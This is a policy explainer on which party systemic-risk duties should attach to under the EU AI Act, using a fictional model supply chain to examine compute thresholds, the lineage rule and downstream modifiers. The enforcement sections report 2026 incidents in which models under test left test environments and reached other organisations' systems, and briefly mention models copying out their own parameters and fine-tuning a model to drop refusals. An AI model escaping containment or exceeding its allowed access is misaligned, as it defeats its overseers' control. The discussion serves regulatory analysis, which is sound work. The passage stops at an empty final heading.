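# Model, Provider or Deployed System: What Systemic-Risk Duties for AI Should Attach To

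## What a designation is and the four things it can attach to

Most regulation applies to everyone who carries on an activity, whatever their size. A few laws single out particular firms, products or services whose failure or misuse could damage a whole market or society, and place extra duties on whoever is responsible for them. The legal act or rule that singles them out is a designation. An authority may designate by name, as when a government body declares one insurance company systemically important. A designation may also take effect automatically once a measure such as revenue or monthly users passes a threshold set in the rule.

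Governments turned to designation in finance after the 2008 crisis. The European Union has since applied the idea to online platforms through its Digital Services Act (DSA) and to artificial intelligence through its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Designation is more complicated for AI because a legislature could designate several different things. It can attach the extra duties to a trained model, to the firm that trains it, or to a product or service that somebody builds on it. It can also try to reach a composite system of models, software tools and users whose joint behaviour produces the risk even where no single part would. The choice determines which harms somebody has to guard against in advance.

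### Why some laws single out a few

The EU's stated ground for stricter duties on very large platforms and search engines is that size can change the kind of harm as well as the amount. *DSA Recital 76* says these services may cause societal risks "different in scope and impact" from those of smaller platforms, and that their providers should therefore meet the highest standard of due diligence. CERRE's *What is the harm in size*, a think-tank paper from when the DSA was still a proposal, identified this link between size and potential harm as the law's starting point. The link is an assumption, and a shaky one for AI models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives the example of sexualised fake images of real people, which ordinary image generators produce without help from the most advanced models.

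A more modest argument for a high threshold is that regulators have limited expertise. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count between five and ten firms in the United States that build the most advanced systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Few officials understand that work, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that to remain true even with unlimited funding. A high threshold lets those officials work where they matter most and leaves start-ups alone. Hacker and colleagues accept reasons of this sort and also see value in a bright line, but they note that a model below the line can still cause the harm. The legislature has decided not to spend effort on such a model but has not found it safe.

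Finance offers one more reason. *Activities Are Not Enough!*, a paper on insurers, investment banks and similar firms, distinguishes entity-based regulation, in which an authority picks individual firms for stricter supervision, from activity-based regulation, in which rules apply to a risky activity whoever carries it out. *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (Borio, Claessens and Tarashev, 2022), a policy brief by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, explains why entity-based rules are at the core of financial stability regulation. Much of finance combines activities inside one firm, as when a bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw tomorrow and lends the money for twenty years, and a rule that applies to the whole firm constrains the combination. The brief also argues that regulators need not treat all competitors alike to contain systemic risk.

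Each approach has gaps, though, which the IMF (2014) illustrated with a grid of firms and activities. Lending can move to investment funds if the rules cover only banks, and a bank can move into another, unregulated activity if they cover only lending. *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, the full-length paper behind the brief of the same title, concludes that adopting both approaches helps make up for the weaknesses of each.

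### One supply chain and the words for its parts

The firms below are fictional, but nothing about them is unusual. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Party | What it does | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A | Trains model M | Revenue of $2 billion; 4×10²⁵ FLOP of training compute |
| Firm D | Supplies a small model | Size left open |
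| Integrator B | Fine-tunes M, adds tools and D's model, and sells the resulting agent | Revenue of $400 million; 5×10²⁴ FLOP of fine-tuning; 300 banks as customers; 50 million monthly EU users of a consumer version |
| Bank C | Uses the agent for payments, where it deals with other firms' agents | One of the 300 banks |

M, which A has made, is a model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining a model of this kind as its trained parameters, which are the numbers it has learned from data, and its architecture, which is the design of the network that uses them. It defines an AI system as the model plus further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several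 models with a chat window, web access and other parts. M is also what the EU calls a general-purpose AI model, one that can do a wide range of tasks competently and that other firms can build into many products.

B has mostly added a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions or other models to work with. The scaffold turns M into an agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking actions (here, moving money) with little human oversight. B has also fine-tuned M, which means training it further for a narrower purpose, using an eighth as much compute as A used to train the original. Adding tools changes only the system, but fine-tuning alters the parameters, so B has also changed the model under the definition that Sun and colleagues propose.

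Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 legal, standards and policy documents, and found that existing definitions of AI models and systems are ambiguous and inconsistent, especially at the boundary between the two. In its published answers to questions about the AI Act, the European Commission avoids having to classify agents as one or the other. It says that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system, so the rules for both apply.

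The remaining terms refer to people and organisations. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces that part of the AI Act, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A is the provider of M. B is the provider of the agent and, because it builds a model into a system, also a "downstream provider", or integrator for short. C is a deployer because it uses the agent in its own work. One firm can hold several of these roles. If A sold its own agent, it would be both the provider of the model and the downstream provider.

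The 50 million consumers are not deployers, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. D may not be a provider. The definition of a provider covers AI systems and general-purpose models, so D falls outside it if its small model does one narrow job and D sells it as a bare component.

### Trigger, duty-bearer and scope of duty

Deciding whether the law should regulate models or companies involves three choices. The trigger is the property measured to decide whether the duties apply. The duty-bearer is the legal person who must comply. The scope of duty is what that person must manage, which might be one model, one service, or everything the firm does.

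The AI Act separates what triggers a duty from who bears it. Its best-known trigger is a model's training compute. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, as Hacker and colleagues explain, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities that put it in the most demanding class. M was trained with four times that much compute. But M can't write a risk assessment or pay a fine, so the duties fall on A. Any law triggered by a model has to bind some person or organisation. The DSA has the same structure, but its trigger is the number of users. When a platform or search engine reaches 45 million monthly users in the EU, the company behind it owes extra duties concerning that service.

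Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a trigger based on the firm, and they discuss that trigger separately from the content of the duties. Their sample trigger is spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They mention that the duties might then cover how a developer guards its algorithmic secrets and whether it watches for saboteurs on its own staff, neither of which is a property of any model. A legislature could also combine a trigger based on the model with duties that cover the whole firm, or the reverse. It might use M's training compute to identify A and then require A to manage every model it runs, including those it keeps in-house. Or it might identify A by its spending and require only a test report on M. Calling the first law "model-based" and the second "entity-based" would describe their triggers correctly but badly mislead anyone who wanted to know what A must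 do.

A duty-bearer's obligations can also be narrow. Under EU guidance from July 2025, a firm that modifies a model heavily enough becomes a provider itself, but according to *General-purpose AI models*, a summary by the law firm CMS, its obligations cover only the modification.

Sun and colleagues recount two disputes that depended on choices like these. The first was about who is responsible. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It faulted them rather than the underlying model because it found that components of the app had drawn the material out. The second dispute, in Italy, was about scope. In 2023 the country's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, the model behind it at the time, and let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. The remedy applied to the service,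 so any personal data the model had absorbed may well have remained in it.

### What "systemic" means

Legislators justify designation by pointing to systemic risk, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. The oldest meaning comes from finance. Hacker and colleagues trace it through the EU regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board, which refers to "a risk of disruption in the financial system" with serious consequences for the wider economy, and through the finance scholars Kaufman and Scott, who reserve the term for the breakdown of an entire system rather than its individual parts. Schwarcz later stressed the mechanism, in which one event sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. Suppose that C's agent, which need not run on a highly capable model, misreads an instruction and holds back payments. The banks waiting for the money run short and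 hold back their own payments, which leaves other banks short in turn.

Hacker and colleagues add a variant that needs no contagion. When hundreds of products are built on the same model, a single flaw in it can affect them all at once, so the 300 banks that bought B's agent could fail together even if none of them owed another money.

The AI Act, by contrast, defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", a definition that many have criticized. In the example, the concern is what M can do, such as helping an attacker break into bank networks better than weaker models could. That risk can arise without B's agent.

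Bengio and colleagues use the term in yet another way, and acknowledge that their usage differs. They define systemic risks as those that result from widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. Their glossary defines them slightly differently, as risks that arise from changes in human behaviour, organisational practices or societal structures rather than directly from what AI can do. If the 300 banks let their payments staff go and nobody is left who could do the work by hand, that would count. So would a gradual loss of judgement among 50 million people who have stopped checking what the agent tells them.

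The two AI uses of "systemic" hardly overlap. Hacker and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice for model providers specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Bengio and colleagues place cyberattacks, manipulation, and biological and chemical weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. They reserve "systemic" for effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. So two officials can agree that systemic risk deserves a designation but disagree about what to measure, because one who fears capability will test the model while one who fears mass dependence will count users. Contagion probably needs a different measure, since it depends on which firms are connected to one another.

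### Four questions for any regime

The example makes it possible to compare laws that have little else in common by asking, for each law, what the regulator measures, whom the law binds, what that party must manage, and which risks nobody has to manage.

The first three have answers in the text of the law. The fourth takes more work, because one has to start from each risk and look for a party responsible for it. A risk is unassigned when it falls within no designated party's scope of duty, so the designation makes nobody responsible for preventing the harm. Causing the harm does not thereby become lawful, and a court may still award damages afterwards, or a banking supervisor may step in under another statute.

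Some risks in the chain are easy to assign to a firm. A is the obvious party to test whether M itself can help an attacker, and if A's security is poor enough for a rival to steal M, only A can fix it. Risks from the combination that B sells are harder to assign. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks dangerous biological data and a much weaker model that has some. Each might pass a test alone, but the danger arises when they work together. B has similarly joined M to D's model, but three firms are involved and A may not know that D exists.

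For payments, C's agent deals with agents that other firms built, using models that A never saw and instructions that B never wrote. The payments could go wrong even if every agent did exactly what its maker intended, because each agent reacts to the others. Testing M would not reveal this, and neither would testing B's agent by itself. C is closest to the problem, but a bank generally can't inspect the model inside a product it has bought, so a law that gave C the duty would make it responsible for a risk it couldn't control.

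## The EU AI Act: designating a model

The AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide models in its most demanding class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A company with one model in this class and five outside it owes the extra duties only for the one. The company's size plays no part in the usual classification. The rules for this class have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

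### How a model enters the class

Only a general-purpose model can be classified as having systemic risk, and the Act's definition of "general-purpose" contains no number. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative threshold of more than 10²³ FLOP of training compute for models that can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition even at 10²⁴ FLOP because its task is too narrow, while a smaller model can qualify if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

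Under Article 51, a model can be classed as posing systemic risk in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as amended to July 2026. The first is if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The second is if the Commission decides, using criteria in Annex XIII, that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

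Article 51 provides for officials to measure a model's capabilities with benchmarks. In practice, they rely on the same article's presumption that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative compute has high-impact capabilities. The Commission must change this threshold when technical progress makes it out of date, but it was unchanged in the July 2026 text.

The European Commission explains why it uses compute in its defense of the lower threshold, 10²³. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data into a single number, which providers can estimate fairly easily. No list of capabilities could cover everything such models do, and a small firm needs a test it can check for itself. The Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and says it may change its approach. For the higher threshold, compute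 has another advantage over benchmarks, because a developer has to reserve the chips and so knows the figure before the model exists.

### What counts as training compute

The 10²⁵ figure covers more than the main training run. With some exceptions, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

| Counts towards the total | Does not count |
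|---|---|
| Pre-training, the first large run that builds general abilities, and later fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to find its faults |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training other models whose parameters go into this one | Training a "parent" model that serves only as a teacher, a technique called distillation |
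| Any other compute that directly updates the parameters | Failed experiments, exploratory research, and auxiliary models that only score the model's answers |

Providers may estimate the total from their hardware or from the model's design. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. Suppose firm A trains M on 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they run at half that speed. Together they perform 10¹⁹ operations a second, so A would pass 10²⁵ on the twelfth day and reach M's 4×10²⁵ after about 46 days.

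The other method, for a common type of large language model, counts six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. If M had 400 billion parameters and A trained it on 16.7 trillion tokens, the result would again be about 4×10²⁵ operations.

An estimate may be off by as much as 30 per cent. This makes no difference for M, but a firm that reports 8×10²⁴ in good faith could have used slightly more than 10²⁵.

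The count also covers only computation used for training. When a model runs for an hour on a hard question, or a scaffold calls it a thousand times to finish one task, that computation doesn't count unless the developer trains on the results. A product can therefore become much more capable without its underlying model getting any closer to the threshold.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

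Article 52 sets out the procedure for applying the presumption. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The second trigger matters more, because the provider plans its compute in advance. The Commission expects an estimate before the large pre-training run begins, so A has to report M when it has only budgeted for the compute and reserved the chips. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking its compute, since later training can push the total over.

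With its notification, a provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof. It might submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, to show that the model won't be among the most advanced. The European Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards have already made the model safe. In its view, such a model still poses systemic risk, and the safeguards are part of how the provider manages that risk.

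The duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, even while the provider contests its classification, and they end only if the Commission accepts the provider's argument. Even then, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

In designation proper, the Commission names a model by its own decision. It can do this when a provider should have notified it and didn't, in which case the duties apply retroactively from the day the model met the condition. It can also designate a model that never crossed the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. In that case, the duties start when the provider learns of the decision.

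For the second purpose the Commission applies the criteria in Annex XIII. Most of them describe the model: its number of parameters, the quality or size of its training data, its training compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its results on evaluations, including how autonomous it is and what tools it can use. The others describe its market: the number of registered end users, and whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market, which is presumed once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it.

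Under Article 52, a provider whose model was designated under Annex XIII can request a reassessment after six months if it has new and objective reasons, and again six months after any refusal. A provider whose model was classified through the compute presumption can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, but the article has no matching procedure for reassessing that model as it ages.

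### The duties that follow

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, inform the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
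- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

Providers of free, open-source models are normally exempt from some of the ordinary paperwork, but the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so their providers owe the ordinary duties as well as these four. The European Commission interprets "serious incident" to include a leak of a model's parameters, even when the model copies itself out. The fine for breaching the duties can be up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For A, with revenue of $2 billion, the maximum is $60 million.

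These duties arise from a model but also govern part of how the firm is run. Many providers demonstrate compliance by signing the EU's code of practice, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers the part on who inside the company is responsible. Signatories must assign four jobs (overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who own it, and providing assurance) and give the people who do them enough staff, money, information and computing power. Testing M would not show whether A has done this. Security also has to cover more than M, since a thief who gets into A's network may be able to reach any of A's models, whether or not the AI Act covers them.

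### One pre-training run, one model

Article 51 classifies models but does not specify when a variant counts as a separate model. Developers constantly produce variants by fine-tuning, merging parameters from several versions, storing the parameters less precisely so that the model costs less to run, and training small models to imitate large ones. Sun and colleagues propose defining a model as its parameters and architecture, which would make many of these variants different models.

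The European Commission takes a much broader view. A model's life begins with the large pre-training run, and whatever the same provider develops from that run afterwards is still the same model, before or after release. "Model" in the guidelines therefore means a lineage. If A makes a version of M for chat and another for coding, and updates both next spring, it has one model with one set of documents to keep current. Its compute total also keeps growing. A lineage that starts at 8×10²⁴ FLOP can enter the systemic-risk class a year after release, once its provider has spent another 2×10²⁴ or so on further training. (B's fine-tuning of M follows separate rules, because B is a different company.)

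Under the lineage reading, a provider cannot avoid its duties by renaming a version, and each weekly update does not need a new classification. The reading can also give providers more time to comply. Providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission extends that grace period to the model's entire lifecycle. An update released in late 2026 would therefore seem to get the extra time if it descends from an old enough pre-training run, even though a new model of equal ability would not.

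Distillation is harder to classify. Suppose A trains a small model on M's answers. The guidelines mention distillation among the techniques that blur the boundary between models, and anything A develops downstream of M's pre-training run counts as part of M, which suggests that the small model does too. But if the small model has a large pre-training run of its own, it starts a new lineage, and the compute rules then let A exclude the 4×10²⁵ FLOP used to train M. A would have to count the compute used to generate M's answers if A kept them private, but that may be very little by comparison. The small model could therefore have much of M's ability while falling well below the compute threshold.

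A new pre-training run also gives the provider a new model, whatever the firm learned from the last one. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out that if regulators restrict a model after an incident, the provider can answer that it has shut the model down and now uses another. Pandit would rather ask which powers could stop such incidents from happening again. An order about one model seems a weak remedy if the way the firm runs its tests caused the incident.

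### Models that stay inside the firm

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before release, except testing in real-world conditions. Yet the Commission told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

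The exclusion and the notification duty can't both hold without some qualification. If the exclusion covered everything before release, a provider would have nothing to notify when it planned a training run, and Article 52 clearly requires it to notify. Perhaps the exclusion depends on the provider's intention. In discussing the start of the rules, the European Commission refers to providers that are training a model "with a view to placing it on the market". On that reading, M is covered from the beginning because A intends to sell it, while a pure experiment is not covered. But plans change, and a firm can decide late in development whether a model was an experiment.

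Under the lineage rule, once A has released any version of M, an unreleased version from the same pre-training run is still M, which is already on the market, so the research exclusion hardly applies. The rule does not settle the more difficult case of a model N, from a separate run, that A has never offered to anybody.

N may still count as "placed on the market" because of how A uses it. The European Commission's guidelines include a model used for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. N would almost certainly be covered if A used it to screen job applicants in Paris, but probably not if A's researchers only tried out ideas on it. It is unclear whether N would be covered if it wrote much of the code that keeps A's commercial service running, because the guidelines give no measure of "essential".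 This is likely to be the most common case, since developers already use their own models heavily to build the next ones.

Lawyers differ on how far the Act covers models used only internally. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a law firm's briefing, says that the Act generally doesn't apply to them, and treats the two situations in the guidelines as exceptions. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that what they keep in-house is outside the Act's scope. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out four ways to read the Act's opening provisions as covering internal use. He then tests these readings against several objections and calls the exception for scientific research especially complex.

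The dispute became urgent in 2026, when models under test at several companies got into other organisations' computers. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as "product legislation", built around the moment a product goes on the market, and saw no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then. An unnamed Commission official took a middle position in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market.

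That position undermines risk assessment and security, which are supposed to prevent an escape. If the Act applies only after one, the provider had no duty under it to do either in time, and incident reporting would be almost the only duty left with a purpose. The Commission's statement about the whole lifecycle avoids this problem but is hard to reconcile with the research exclusion. A court may eventually have to choose between the two readings.

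### Does the definition fit the risk?

The definition of systemic risk causes problems even for a model that is clearly on the market. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to, for example, health, security or fundamental rights. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the chain of firms that build on the models. Reach therefore counts only for risks that come from high-impact capabilities.

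Hacker and colleagues object that this limits systemic risk to what the most advanced models can do. A mediocre model can discriminate on a large scale or repeat the same false statements across thousands of products, so these harms may fall outside the definition even when they damage institutions.

Annex XIII offers an apparent remedy by letting the Commission designate a model for its impact alone, but it leaves the provider's duties unclear. If 20,000 European businesses use a model with modest capabilities, the annex presumes a high market impact, and the Commission could designate the model. Its provider would then have to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which the Act defines as specific to capabilities that this model doesn't have. The provider could argue that it has nothing to assess. The Commission would presumably reply that Article 51 treats an equivalent impact as sufficient.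 That reading makes better sense of the annex, but it is hard to reconcile with the words "specific to".

Counting users also works poorly for a model that reaches people through other firms' products. If A sold M only to B, M would have one business customer and, indirectly, 300 banks and 50 million consumers. The annex doesn't specify which of these to count.

Specialised models expose a different gap. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output, which suggests that its drafters had biological models in mind. ESM3, a model that generates proteins, is the obvious candidate. But anyone who wants the Commission to designate ESM3 must first show that it is general-purpose, and the Commission's indicative test is based on language, images or video. The guidelines allow exceptions for a model that displays "significant generality" without meeting the test. It is debatable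 whether performing many different tasks within protein science counts as generality, and the answer does not depend on how dangerous the proteins might be.

The European Commission says the level of capability that counts as "most advanced" is not fixed, and it expects that level to change as models improve. If another firm trained a model exactly as capable as M three years from now, it could argue in its notification that the model was nowhere near the most advanced. It might well succeed, although A failed with the same argument about the same abilities. M itself could leave the class if the Commission raised the compute threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker as before.

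There is a case for letting the line move. Once dozens of freely available models can do what M does, strict duties on A alone prevent very little, and banks and software makers have had time to repair the weaknesses that M could find. A regulator with a small staff should probably focus on the newest models. This is a good argument about the extra risk that M adds, but a weaker one about the total risk, which may have grown as the ability spread. The Act counts a risk as "systemic" only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, so a danger that becomes common enough no longer qualifies, and by then no provider has a duty under Article 55 to manage it.

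### Enforcement since August 2026

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal information requests that the AI Office sent in late August. One set concerned security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, though Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office.

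The Office can also evaluate a model itself, demand mitigation measures, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. Restriction, withdrawal and recall are of limited use against a model that its provider never placed on that market. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* also reports that the 60-member scientific panel, which can alert the Commission to an undesignated model, had held its first meeting by the end of July.

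Soares reported in September that the Commission had admitted that OpenAI failed to report a May incident in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software packages. Soares says the AI Act required the report. If so, the Act covers at least some events during testing. The duty to report already applied in May, but the power to fine companies for breaking it had not yet taken effect.

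On 9 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that her officials were still analysing the two companies' replies to the earlier requests, that they had sent both companies further questions the previous Friday, and that opening investigations was possible. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Punto Informatico may therefore have overstated the matter in October when they wrote that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The new questions cover how many incidents there have been and which of them happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, partly because the companies don't always know what their own agents are doing, and that it had learned of some cases from the press.

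As of early November there was no public sign that the Commission had designated any model or published the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires. A model above 10²⁵ FLOP enters the class without being designated, so the class may have members already. But without any designations, Annex XIII and its user counts remain untested. The missing list matters more to outsiders. Article 52 sets no date for publishing it and lets the Commission protect trade secrets, but until it appears, B and its 300 banks have to rely on A to tell them whether M is in the class, or guess from what A has disclosed about its training.

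### The risks around firm A

A's own position is fairly clear. M is far enough above the threshold that A would struggle to rebut the presumption unless the most advanced models had moved well ahead. A must test whether M can help someone break into a bank, protect M's parameters, and report any serious harm M causes. Since A has to consider how others use M, it must take into account that integrators turn M into agents. A should foresee the risk if giving M tools makes its hacking skill more dangerous.

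Its duties cover much less beyond that. A flaw in M that makes B's agent misread payment instructions at all 300 banks on the same morning could do great damage, but misreading an instruction is hardly a capability of the most advanced models. Payment failures that arise between C's agent and other firms' agents are even less likely to be covered, and A may be unable to observe them. D's small model doesn't count towards M's compute and may not be a general-purpose model at all. Article 55 doesn't clearly make A responsible for any of these risks, and it makes B responsible only if B's changes to M make B a provider too.

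## The EU AI Act downstream: who answers when a model is modified or built into a product

Integrator B fine-tuned firm A's model M and built it into an agent, so under the AI Act it might owe duties for both the altered model and the agent. B owes duties for the model only if it changed M so much that the European Commission regards B as the provider of a new model. B is the provider of the agent either way, but most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply only to uses classed as high-risk.

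### The one-third test

Under the AI Act, a firm can turn someone else's general-purpose model into a new model by modifying it, but the Act doesn't specify how large the change must be. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a "downstream modifier" as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third as much compute as training the original model did.

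A trained M with 4×10²⁵ FLOP, so the threshold for modifying M is a third of that, about 1.3×10²⁵ FLOP. B used 5×10²⁴ FLOP for fine-tuning, an eighth of A's total, and therefore has no duties as a model provider.

The European Commission chose a fraction over a fixed amount because training a model with more parameters on the same text takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would catch light changes to large models and miss thorough changes to small ones. B trains the same parameters as A, so the ratio of their compute equals the ratio of their tokens. A used 16.7 trillion tokens. B would have to use more than 5.6 trillion to become a provider, and its fine-tuning comes to about 2.1 trillion.

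The Commission admits that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking". A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that many European businesses modify existing models, and that those making small changes "should not be unduly burdened".

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm summary, notes that the test never applies to the original provider. Under the lineage rule, A could double the compute it has used on M and still have one model. The same training can therefore produce a new model or a new version of an old one, depending on who does it.

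It isn't always obvious who modified a model. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model on the developer's own servers, so the customers supply data but never receive the parameters. The European Commission would judge such cases individually and says control over the parameters may be an important factor. If B had fine-tuned M this way, the Commission might attribute the modification to A, and A would then have to manage the result as part of M.

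### When the original figure is unknown

B can apply the one-third test only if it knows roughly how much compute A used, and A may not want to disclose that. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at one third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3×10²⁴) when the original model has systemic risk, and one third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3×10²²) for other general-purpose models.

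| Original model | Line if B knows or can estimate the compute | Fallback line | Result for B's 5×10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, 4×10²⁵ FLOP | 1.3×10²⁵ | 3.3×10²⁴ | Provider only under the fallback |
| A larger model, 5×10²⁶ FLOP | 1.7×10²⁶ | 3.3×10²⁴ | Provider only under the fallback |

Under the fallback, B becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk, although its training is the same. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 4 for M and by a factor of 50 for the larger model. The fallback is therefore harshest for firms that modify the largest models, whose developers may have the most reason to keep their figures private.

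A strict default discourages B from staying ignorant on purpose, but it also gives A some power over B. A can influence whether B owes systemic-risk duties by sharing or withholding one number, and A may be competing with B for the same banks.

B doesn't need the exact figure, because it stays outside as long as M took at least 1.5×10²⁵ FLOP to train, three times what B used. Estimates may be off by up to 30 per cent, so a sound estimate of 2.2×10²⁵ FLOP would be enough. B might be able to make one if A has published M's size and the amount of training text.

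B must also know whether M has systemic risk, since that determines which fallback applies. Suppose another firm spends 10²³ FLOP modifying a model whose training compute it can't estimate. If the original model has systemic risk, the firm is well below the threshold and has no duties as a model provider. If it doesn't, the firm is above the threshold and becomes a provider. Oddly, modifying the less dangerous model brings more duties.

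### Changes that the test misses

B's scaffold, including its connection to D's model, uses no training compute, so rebuilding it never brings B closer to 1.3×10²⁵ FLOP. Separate draft guidance deals with assessing combined systems as a whole.

Fine-tuning can also make a model dangerous with little compute. Suppose a firm obtains M's parameters and uses 10²¹ FLOP, one forty-thousandth of the original compute, to train M to help with attacks it used to refuse to assist. The firm has arguably made a "significant change" in systemic risk, which is the Commission's underlying standard, but it is far below the one-third compute threshold. The Commission can depart from that threshold because it is only indicative. Whether it would is harder to predict, because in its published answers to common questions it says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and gives the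 one-third figure as the condition.

A may have to anticipate such changes instead. The guidelines place duties on a modifier above the line partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This suggests that A can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and should include them in its own assessment. The Commission does not draw that conclusion explicitly, though, and A has little control over M's parameters once other firms hold copies.

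If three firms modify M in turn, each adding 10²⁵ FLOP of training to the latest version, each stays below the threshold of 1.3×10²⁵ and none becomes a provider. Together they have used three quarters as much compute as A did, and a single firm doing the same training would have become a provider less than halfway through. The guidelines contain no rule for adding up the compute of successive modifiers.

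The threshold may also rise from one firm to the next, if the "original model" is the version each firm received. The second firm would then start from a model trained with 5×10²⁵ FLOP and could use up to 1.7×10²⁵ more. Three successive firms that each stayed just below their own threshold would produce a model with about 2.4 times M's compute, and none of them would be its provider. It is also unclear whether one firm's repeated modifications count together. If they do, B would become a provider with its third fine-tuning run of 5×10²⁴ FLOP on M.

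A similar gap exists just below the threshold for systemic risk. Suppose an original model was trained with 8×10²⁴ FLOP, which does not meet the 10²⁵ presumption, and another firm adds 2.5×10²⁴, slightly less than a third of the original compute. The modified model's total is 1.05×10²⁵ FLOP, but the second firm isn't a provider under the indicative test. The original developer's total is still 8×10²⁴ because the other firm wasn't acting on its behalf. Apparently neither has to notify the Commission. The same can happen with any original model between 7.5×10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, unless the Commission sets aside the one-third figure and relies on its broader standard.

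The European Commission could close these gaps without new legislation, because it set the one-third test itself in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). It has said it will review the guidelines when experience or technology makes that necessary, and it may amend or withdraw them. As of May 2026, their official page still gave 18 July 2025 as the publication date. Two months later, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended much of the Act but added no threshold for modified models. It did make the guidelines' description of the AI Office's powers over AI systems out of date.

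### What a modifier owes

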